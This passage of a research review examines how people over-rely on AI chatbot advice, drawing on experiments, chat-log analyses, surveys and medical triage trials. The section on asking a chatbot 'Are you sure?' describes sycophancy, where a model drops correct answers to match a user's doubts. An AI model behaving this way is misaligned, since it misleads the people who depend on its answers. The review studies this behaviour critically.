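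Wrong advice still harmed people who received payment and feedback. They solved 64% of puzzles alone but only 46% when the chatbot was wrong. This 19-point gap is larger than the 12-point gap among people without payment or feedback, although the comparison is rough because it rests on a single puzzle per person. Payment and feedback improved people's own reasoning as well as their handling of the advice, so more of them would have been right without the wrong advice.

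Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot show which had more effect. This matters for non-experts, who may have plenty of money at stake but seldom get feedback. The shop owner would behave like the paid participants only if told after each question whether the chatbot had been right.

### When people can say "I don't know"

People facing a real decision can often wait or take the cautious course. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether having an AI answer available makes people less likely to decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about details in films, such as the color of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them.

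People rarely declined to answer when they had AI. In the second experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for its advice declined 3%. The drop was large in all five experiments, although the share of questions that unpaid participants declined without AI varied from 17% to 44%. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or saw it automatically.

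The researchers chose questions about small visual details in films to make the AI fail. Such details seldom appear in online text, so a language model is likely to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong, so following its advice was bound to lower accuracy. In every experiment after the first, participants saw recorded answers from the model, three for each question. Unpaid participants in the last three experiments got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI did no better than someone who copied the advice every time, who would have scored about 11%, because 2 of the 18 recorded answers would probably have counted as right by the paper's own answer key.

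The scoring may also have widened the gap. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and "a car" counted as correct. A person without AI could earn the point with that vague answer, while a person who copied the AI's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, lost it. Even so, the overall drop is too large to come only from people using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Some must have given up answers, or at least sensible guesses, that would have been right.

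Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was so poor. But the participants got no feedback and could not have known the advice was poor. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films could reasonably expect a good answer. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the vehicle question but were frequently right on the others. If participants had used one of those models, answering would often have been better than saying "I don't know". As the paper acknowledges, it remains untested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right.

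The experiments show that people could not, or did not, tell invented details from real ones. Only the third experiment measured confidence. Among unpaid people, it averaged 30 on a 100-point scale without AI and 76 with it, even though those with AI were right far less often.

#### Paying for right answers

In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong.

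Payment had modest effects. In the fourth experiment, where a reminder of the rule appeared with every question, paid participants with AI asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment. Their accuracy was 16%, up from 11%. They declined 8% of questions, up from 2%, while paid participants without AI declined 41%.

These percentages imply that, under the payment rule, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without it lost about half a cent. Nearly everyone with AI would have done better by declining most questions. But paid participants in the previous experiment had an average confidence of 74 when they had AI, and someone who believes they have a 74% chance of being right should answer. The incentive to be careful did little because people misjudged how likely the advice was to be wrong.

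Shaw and Nave's incentives had a larger effect, perhaps because their participants also received feedback. The tasks also differed in how easily a person could check an answer by reasoning. Adding up the prices shows whether the ball costs 10 cents, but someone who hasn't seen a film can't work out what its characters drive. A non-expert's legal question is often closer to the film question.

### Overestimating how well it went

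On the film questions, people were highly confident in answers that were nearly all wrong. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people were overconfident even where AI improved their results. In the study, led by Aalto University in Finland, 246 people solved 20 LSAT logic problems with GPT-4o and had to send it at least one message per problem.

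Participants who used GPT-4o got 13.0 problems right on average but believed they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.5, so the chatbot seems to have helped. But GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the participants who used it. A second study with 452 people included its own group without AI, paid participants for judging their scores accurately, and found the same pattern.

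Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 in right answers and 77 in wrong ones. The right answer would have the higher confidence rating in about 62% of pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence would be a weak guide for a non-expert deciding which answers to check.

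Participants seem to have overestimated their scores largely because they overestimated the chatbot's accuracy. They thought the AI would have solved around 18 problems alone, roughly four too many. Some of the overestimate may be unrelated to AI, since participants also thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, two more than the earlier sample solved.

The size and direction of the error depend on the model. If people used a newer model that solved 19 of the 20 problems and still estimated 16.5, they would underestimate their results. The study shows that people did not know how good GPT-4o was at these problems, but not that they will always expect too much of AI.

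Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants sent the chatbot only one message per question, often copying in the problem and accepting the reply. The researchers suggest that these brief exchanges gave people few clues about how well they were doing. However, the experiment's screen had a button for copying the problem, which made this easy to do.

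#### Does knowing about AI help?

The most widely repeated finding from Aalto, that people with higher AI literacy were more overconfident, has weaker evidence behind it than the claim suggests. Participants rated their own knowledge on a questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Only technical understanding had a statistically significant link with overestimating one's score. The correlation was 0.21, which means that differences in technical understanding account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation.

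The ratings were self-assessments, so the link might also reflect a general tendency to rate oneself highly. The result casts doubt on whether technical knowledge protects people from overconfidence, but it isn't evidence that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. Teaching them which questions chatbots get wrong might have a different effect.

#### Evidence that points the other way

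Using AI doesn't always lead people to overrate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, compared participants' predicted and actual scores on a six-question final test. Every group underestimated itself. Those who had worked without AI got 0.9 more questions right than they predicted, and those who had used AI alone got 0.5 more. The differences between groups could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the Aalto result, because predicting a test score is a different task from judging answers a chatbot has just helped write. But it suggests the overconfidence may not extend to everything people do after using AI.

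In several experiments, people's confidence did not track errors in AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Bo and colleagues found that people's confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after they chose wrongly between the advice and their own answer than after they chose correctly. The bean task showed no such pattern overall.

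### Which causes the evidence supports

The experiments give good evidence that wrong AI advice can displace a person's own judgment. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment and the film-question experiment both assigned access to AI at random, and in both, people who got bad advice gave fewer right answers than people who got none. The bad advice must therefore have led people to miss some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

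There is also good evidence that AI access can raise confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access raised average confidence from 65 to 77, even though about half of the advice was wrong. The rise was much larger in the film study.

It is less clear whether the extra confidence causes people to accept wrong answers. Participants reported their confidence after answering, so accepting the advice could have raised it. Trust in AI could also produce both the confidence and the acceptance. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who trusted AI more followed its advice more readily, and in the first they were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. But the researchers measured trust after the puzzles and did not manipulate it, so these results are correlations.

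Fluency is a plausible reason people accept wrong answers. Shaw and Nave, like Marcoccia and colleagues, suggest that people take smooth writing as a sign of reliability. Neither team isolated this effect, which would require giving some participants a polished version of a wrong answer and others a clumsy version of the same answer. Participants might have accepted a bare "Fiat 500" just as often because they had no answer of their own.

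Marcoccia and colleagues list two other possible explanations for the fall in "I don't know" answers. People may trust AI, or having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one. Each cause would need a different remedy. If trust is the main problem, people need better information about how often chatbots are wrong. If smooth writing is the problem, a change in style might help. If people accept an answer because they have nothing else, the only remedy may be another source of advice.

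People may also accept wrong answers because they don't make the effort to check them, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when checking took less work or paid more. Paying people also made them ask for AI advice about films less often, but most wrong answers remained, which suggests that many people would have needed more knowledge as well as more effort to avoid them.

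### From puzzles and trivia to real decisions

These experiments show that people can follow wrong advice even when nothing forces them to. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in real decisions, because the researchers chose the error rate. A chatbot that is wrong half the time gives people more chances to notice mistakes than one that is wrong one time in ten. People who use the more accurate chatbot will see far fewer wrong answers, but they may be less suspicious and follow a larger share of them. Multiplying an 80% follow rate by a real chatbot's error rate would therefore give little more than a guess at how often people follow wrong answers.

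Higher stakes should make people more careful. Nobody in these studies could lose more than a small bonus, whereas the shop owner could owe back taxes. Real users can also take longer, ask follow-up questions and call someone who knows. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Bo and colleagues asked theirs not to consult other resources. Some of the people who followed wrong advice in those experiments might have looked up the answer at home.

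Real decisions are also harder than these experimental tasks in other ways. The mazes and puzzles required no special training, but a question about employment law often does. The most encouraging result in the puzzle experiment also came from people who received immediate feedback, which business owners seldom get.

The film questions resemble non-expert use more closely in one respect, because most participants knew little that could help them judge the answers. But participants had nothing more to do after typing an answer, whereas the shop owner still has to draw up a contract and get the worker to sign it. The owner might have second thoughts while doing this, or the worker might ask why they are not on the payroll. An experiment that ends when someone submits an answer cannot show how often second thoughts or other people's questions stop a bad decision.

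## How often people check, and how

In everyday use, people can question a chatbot's answer, look it up elsewhere or show it to someone before they act. Researchers have tried to find out how often they do this by reading what people type after an answer and by asking them about their habits. Reading chats misses any checking done elsewhere, and what people report about their habits depends on their memory and the wording of the question.

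### Questions and objections in the chat

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Some came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity conversations that people had shared publicly, and the rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers record their conversations. The newest conversations date from October 2025.

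A language model sorted the users' messages into groups. It first set aside about a quarter of them, either because the answer contained nothing that anyone could check or because the message didn't engage with it. That left 368,644 replies, each of which received one of three labels:

- Checking: the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation without offering a different answer.
- Challenging: the user says the answer is wrong or proposes an alternative, whether or not the user is right.
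- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly doing either.

Suppose the AI tells the shop owner that the Saturday worker can be a contractor. If the owner replied "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", that would count as checking. "But I set the hours" would count as challenging the answer, and "Draft the contract" would count as accepting it.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. This figure counts only doubt visible in the user's next message, so the true rate of checking could be higher or lower. An owner who spent an hour on a government website before typing "Draft the contract" would count as accepting the answer. Someone who asks one question, reads the answer and leaves does not appear in the data, because there is no next message to label. Many requests for advice may end this way.

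The model's labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed samples and found that 92% of the challenge labels, 89% of the check labels and 81% of the acceptance labels were correct. Biswas and Lin did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

The study did not assess whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether users questioned the wrong ones. If they did, a rate of 28.7% might be enough. With a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten, for example, that rate could cover every wrong answer. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, people were not detectably more likely to look elsewhere when an answer was wrong.

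#### Where the doubts were concentrated

Users checked or challenged answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In the most critical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five labeled replies, they did so for more than 70% of the answers. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this group, compared with 12% of those that began with a request for information and 5% of those about writing.

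One likely reason, which the study did not test, is that bad technical advice often fails visibly, so users can object without knowing why it failed. With a credence good such as the contractor advice, most non-experts would have little basis for objecting. This matters because challenges were slightly more common than checks in most circumstances. For example, after users accepted an answer, 10.1% of their next replies were challenges and 8.2% were checks.

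People who had just questioned one answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this gap came from differences between conversations, since it became much smaller when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation. One doubt therefore doesn't seem to lead to many others. Some people ask more questions, or some tasks prompt more of them, which fits the finding by Yazan and colleagues that checking was largely a habit.

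The records give little evidence that people question better models less. In the ChatGPT recordings, scrutiny ranged from 20.1% for a version of GPT-3.5 to 34.8% for a version of GPT-4o, the stronger model. The comparison is weak because the two models may have had different users and tasks. It also doesn't cover the much more reliable models of 2026.

The answers often gave people little they could use to check them. About 32% mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, but 1.3% contained a written web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that searched for mentions of authorities was right only about two-thirds of the time and the saved conversations omit some links that users saw.

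### When the answer is a finished document

People may doubt a finished document, such as a contract drafted by a chatbot, less than a paragraph of advice. The AI Fluency Index, published by Claude's developer Anthropic (2026), gives some evidence of this. The company used its own models to look for 11 behaviors in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an app.

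Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice that context was missing.

Anthropic offers three possible explanations. People may assume that work is finished because it looks finished. Facts may matter less in the tasks involved, such as designing a screen layout. Or people may test the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

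The second and third explanations could account for much of the gap in software, but they fit the shop owner's contract less well, because its legal accuracy matters a great deal and the owner cannot test it the way a programmer can run code. The polished appearance of documents like this therefore remains a real concern. But the index combines documents with code and apps, so it does not show whether people check contracts less than they check ordinary answers.

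Anthropic also found that users were 5.6 times more likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined its answers over several exchanges, and it advises people to keep the conversation going. The advice may be sound, but the comparison is poor evidence for it, because the index records whether a behavior appears anywhere in a conversation, and longer conversations give it more chances to appear. Anthropic acknowledges that the results are correlations.

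### What people say they do

Almost everyone who uses chatbots says they check the answers at least sometimes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey by the polling company YouGov of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The survey asked about seven methods of checking separately, so someone who looks up every answer but never discusses one with a friend might not be counted as always verifying.

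The most common methods were searching for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and reading what other people had said about the topic. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. People usually said they checked to be sure of the facts, either for their own use (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%). Fewer (38.9%) said they checked because the subject was important or the stakes were high. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) also found that many people say they verify AI answers in search results, especially about health or politics.

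Only 4.6% of respondents were not at all confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, and 45% were quite or extremely confident. About 81% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days.

Surveys about work seem to show much less checking. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey ran in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

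The question was how often people had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. The 66% includes everyone who did not answer "never". About 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes or more often. The question covered any period and any use of the output at work, so the 66% would include someone who had relied on a single unchecked draft of a minor message.

The same survey asked how often employees check AI output for accuracy before using it. Around half said most of the time or always, and about 4% said never. That is close to the 3.9% in the survey by Warren and colleagues, even though the two surveys' headline figures look as if they came from different populations.

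### Why the figures disagree

Other surveys add to the confusion. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, in the National Law Review, reports that 17.4% of AI users always verify its answers. The security company F-Secure (2026) surveyed 1,500 chatbot users in the United States and Britain and found that 35.5% rarely or never check answers that sound confident. Martin (2025), in *The AI Trust Gap*, surveyed roughly 1,000 US web users on how often they follow the links in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results.

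| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Verifying chatbot answers, by any of seven methods | 3.9% never, 1.4% always |
| National Law Review | Verifying AI-generated information | about 12% rarely or never, 17.4% always |
| F-Secure | Checking answers that sound confident | 35.5% rarely or never |
| Martin | Following links in Google's AI summaries | over 40% rarely or never, 7.7% always |
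| Gillespie and colleagues | Relying on AI output at work without evaluating it | 34% never, 66% at least rarely |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts, and the same behavior can look careful or careless depending on which figure is cited. Someone who gets 100 answers from AI and looks up 30 of them on the web belongs to the 95% who verify sometimes, the 66% who have relied on output without evaluating it, and the 83% who do not always verify. In the conversation records, all 100 answers might count as accepted, because the searches took place outside the chat.

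The surveys also cover different people. An employee may be checking work in a field they know well, and a manager may read it afterwards. Warren and colleagues excluded occasional users, while Martin surveyed people who may have seen AI answers only because Google displayed them. None of these figures is specific to people making decisions in a field they don't understand.

Self-reports probably make people look more careful than they are. Gillespie and colleagues say this about their own results, because people may be reluctant to admit carelessness even in an anonymous survey. The browser records collected by Yazan and colleagues suggest the same. Nearly a third of their participants opened no ordinary website, whereas only about 4% of people in the surveys say they never verify. The comparison is rough, because some of those participants may have consulted other AI tools, and people have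 less reason to check trivia than advice they are about to follow.

#### The claim that 92% never check

An often-repeated statistic is that 92% of people never check AI answers. One version appears in AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a page that promotes an online quiz and attributes the number only to "a 2025 report".

The quiz page doesn't name its source, but it is likely Martin's survey for Exploding Topics, a marketing-research site. The survey found that 7.71% of respondents always follow the links in Google's AI summaries, so 92% do not always do so. The match with the quiz page's figure is strong circumstantial evidence.

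If this is the source, the claim changed in two ways as it spread. "Not always" became "never", although many of the 92% said they followed links sometimes or usually. The claim also widened from clicking links in one Google feature to checking AI answers of every kind. People can check a summary without clicking its links, by searching again or asking someone, and they can click a link without checking anything. The surveys that asked directly about checking found that about 4% never verify, so the 92% figure should not be used.

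### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

Many people check an answer by questioning the chatbot that gave it. In *39% of Americans Verify AI-generated Information Using Google or Other Sources*, a survey by the chatbot vendor ChatOn, 48% of respondents said they double-checked answers by asking follow-up questions, while 39% said they used Google or another source.

Some follow-up questions do lead to a real check. If the shop owner asks for the official page on employment status and reads it, the owner is comparing the answer with a source outside the chatbot. A question can also make the chatbot run a new search or redo a calculation, which may bring in information the first answer lacked. "Are you sure?" doesn't request any of this, and if the chatbot merely replies that it is sure, the owner has no new evidence.

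Like a second chatbot's opinion, the reply is useful only if it differs between right and wrong answers, so the chatbot has to change its answer more often when it is wrong. But the question suggests that the user has doubts, and a model may change its answer to fit those doubts regardless of the facts, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model can also repeat a mistake with complete confidence, because whatever led to the wrong answer may also lead it to produce arguments for that answer.

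In the earlier example of the Saturday worker, one answer in ten is wrong, following a wrong answer costs $2,000, and dropping a right one costs $500. Suppose the owner asks "Are you sure?" every time and drops the advice whenever the chatbot backs down. The rates below are invented.

| How the chatbot responds | Backs down when wrong | Backs down when right | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
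| It can partly recognize its errors | 50% | 10% | $55 |
| It gives way to doubt regardless | 50% | 50% | −$125 |
| It never gives way | 0% | 0% | $0 |

Asking the first chatbot is worthwhile, but the owner shouldn't simply adopt its revised answer. Out of 100 answers, it would withdraw 5 wrong ones and 9 right ones, so a withdrawn answer would more likely have been right than wrong. If it backs down, the owner has reason to stop and get advice. When the second chatbot backs down, the owner learns nothing, because an answer it withdraws is no more likely to be wrong than any other.

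The third chatbot appears harmless in the table, but its reassurance could do harm if users accept it in place of a better check. In an interview for Warren and colleagues, one participant said a "very confident" label would mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who hears "Yes, I'm sure" may also decide they don't need to check.

Usage records cannot show which of these chatbots people have. Biswas and Lin put "Are you sure?" and "What is your source?" under the same label, and did not judge whether the replies to either were accurate. After a check, they found, users accepted the next answer 44% of the time, asked again 22% and challenged it 17%. The remaining messages did not fit any of these labels. So users often moved on after one question, perhaps because the reply had settled the matter or only seemed to.

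The owner can run a small test with questions that an accountant has already settled. When the chatbot gets one right, the owner asks "Are you sure?" and sees whether it changes its answer. A chatbot that drops half of its right answers when asked this has only a 3% chance of keeping five in a row, if each response is independent, so five questions will usually reveal this weakness. Passing the test is less informative, because a chatbot that keeps its right answers may keep its wrong ones too. To find out, the owner would also need to test it on answers known to be wrong.

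## Health decisions by laypeople

Chat records and surveys rarely show whether people who ask a chatbot about a symptom then make the right decision. Health has better evidence than most fields because researchers have run a large randomized trial in which laypeople used chatbots to decide what care they needed. This decision is common. In a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

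### A trial with ten medical scenarios

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Participants read up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and responded as though they had the symptoms at home. They chose between self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

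The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a user.

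| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one in a chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| The model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| The user picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

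On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the models did much worse at naming conditions and somewhat worse at choosing what to do. Across all four groups, 43% of responses gave the right course of action, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the chatbot groups. For choosing the right course of action, which matters more to a patient, the groups did about equally well, and the trial found no detectable difference. In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues wrote that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment, which the trial supports for naming conditions but not for choosing care. Every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the situation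 was, so the chatbots neither created nor corrected that tendency.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a model suggesting indigestion to a user with the gallstones scenario, who had reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came.

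Someone who knows nothing about gallstones has no reason to think the location of the pain matters, so it would be unfair to call them careless for leaving it out. Doctors get such details by asking. In a classic outpatient study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

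The models also made poor use of what users did mention. Two people with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It advised the other to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider over-the-counter painkillers. The sudden onset was an important clue, but the other symptoms together are a warning sign even without it, and a doctor would probably have asked when the headache started.

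The largest drop in accuracy came between the model's reply and the user's final answer. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 of every 100 chats, but users included one in fewer than 35 of every 100 final answers. So in at least a third of chats, the user received a relevant suggestion and left it out.

One reason is that the models mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones. They suggested 2.21 conditions per chat on average, and 34% of these were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 39% of these were correct. If users had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their picks would have been correct, so they were barely able to tell which suggestions were correct.

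#### How much of this was overreliance

A person who chose self-care after reading GPT-4o's advice to rest in a dark room would have overrelied on the model, even if the advice was wrong partly because the person had left out information.

Someone who saw both gallstones, the right answer, and indigestion in a reply and chose indigestion relied too much on a bad suggestion and too little on a good one. Neither error usefully describes the case of someone who skimmed the reply and missed the word "gallstones", because the reply contained the right answer but didn't get it across.

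The published figures do not separate these cases, but they do limit how much overreliance can explain. In about 31 of every 100 chats, the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and overreliance could explain many of the wrong answers there. In at least 34, the user missed a correct suggestion, so overreliance on wrong answers cannot be the whole problem and may not be most of it. Making people warier of chatbots might help users in the first group but could leave those in the second worse off.

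Non-experts can catch a model's errors, though the averages suggest that most participants did not. One participant deliberately held back a symptom and used it to test the model's suggestions, and some users steered the conversation away from a model's mistake. But another participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

#### How far the trial applies today

An outside expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison between chatbot users and the models alone somewhat misleading, because people with expertise and LLM experience had probably written the queries for the models alone. The criticism is partly fair, but it does not affect the comparison with the control group, which had no chatbot and did at least as well as the chatbot users.

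The scenarios are a more serious limitation. Real patients have no written description to draw on, so they can more easily leave something out. But they can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after eating. They also have far more reason to take care than a participant paid £2.25.

All three models are now out of date. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models make far fewer common mistakes and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. Asking more questions should help when users leave out information, but it may help less when the model makes the right suggestion and the user passes over it.

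### When the chatbot conducts the interview

In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot is more useful to people with real symptoms when it asks them questions. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 US users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible causes, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the model chose itself.

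The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five entries included the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. Accuracy was 27.6% higher on average in the four interviewing versions than in the user-led one. It was 78% with the standard questions and 72% when the model chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement did not come from a newer model, since the ordinary version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old by the end of the study.

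In 517 cases, doctors also read the conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. SymptomAI's lists were more often correct, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This is a strong result, but it does not show that the chatbot is more accurate than a doctor during a visit, because these doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. Also, only 9% of participants reported a diagnosis, and some already had one before the chat, which may have shaped how they described their symptoms.

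The study also counted SymptomAI as successful if its list of five possible causes included the right one, and it did not measure what people did with the list. Someone whose list includes both acid reflux and a heart problem still has to decide whether to call an ambulance, and Bean and colleagues found that people are poor at choosing from much shorter lists.

### Tests of answers and tests of decisions

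Most research on medical chatbots involves no users at all. Researchers give a model a written case and score its reply. The share of people who make the right decision depends on more than this:

Right decisions = a·r + (1 − a)·s

Here *a* is the chance that the answer is right, given what the user typed, *r* is the chance that the user follows a right answer, and *s* is the chance that the user does the right thing despite a wrong answer. A benchmark without users estimates *a*, usually from a more complete question than a patient would write, but cannot measure *r* or *s*.

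In an invented example where a is 0.9, r is 0.5 and s is 0.2, 47% of people decide correctly. A much better model that increases a to 0.99 would raise this only to about 50%. Increasing r to 0.8 with the old model would raise it to 74%.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without people would have predicted the results of their study with people. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the matching scenario right. Patients simulated by another LLM did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 61% of cases. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario did not predict how well real people named conditions, and only weakly predicted real people's choice of care.

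#### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reported that the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. It also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that people could manage at home, mostly by suggesting a scheduled doctor's visit.

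The 52% figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses to four written cases, each about either a worsening asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. The result is good evidence that the chatbot has trouble with emergencies that are still developing, but poor evidence that it misses half of all emergencies.

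The chatbot in the test was also told to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six other models. In the original format, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but fell to 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter.

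All of the free-text answers that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. Sixty percent of the free-text answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient had to check or report. Such advice works only if the patient does the check and understands the result, and a test without patients cannot measure either.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that, in borderline cases, adding a friend's or relative's remark that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all of the new recommendations were still medically acceptable. However, someone who describes their own symptoms and adds "my husband says it's nothing" may get different advice as a result.

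Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than needed in 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. An earlier comparison of 16 ChatGPT models, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, found no overall improvement from older to newer models, and the best model was right 78% of the time.

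#### NOHARM and the advice that is missing

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores the potential harm in a model's advice. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Twenty-nine physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model can therefore lose points for recommending a dangerous action or omitting a necessary one.

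In the latest version, from mid-2026, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Tools built for doctors, which search medical literature before answering, did better than general-purpose chatbots.

Omissions are particularly hard for a non-expert to catch. A wrong dose can conflict with the label on the packet, but an answer that fails to mention a needed blood test contains nothing that looks wrong. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, to whom an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

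These percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm patients. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion, and the scoring could count advice as missing if the model only implied it. A test closer to how patients use chatbots at home, which *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) attributes to Draelos and colleagues, found unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, but it used older models such as GPT-4o.

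The NOHARM project also included a randomized study of 101 doctors. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but they often left out good recommendations the model had made, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Since trained doctors also passed over correct advice, a lack of medical knowledge is probably not the only reason the laypeople in the trial by Bean and colleagues did so.

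### Two case reports

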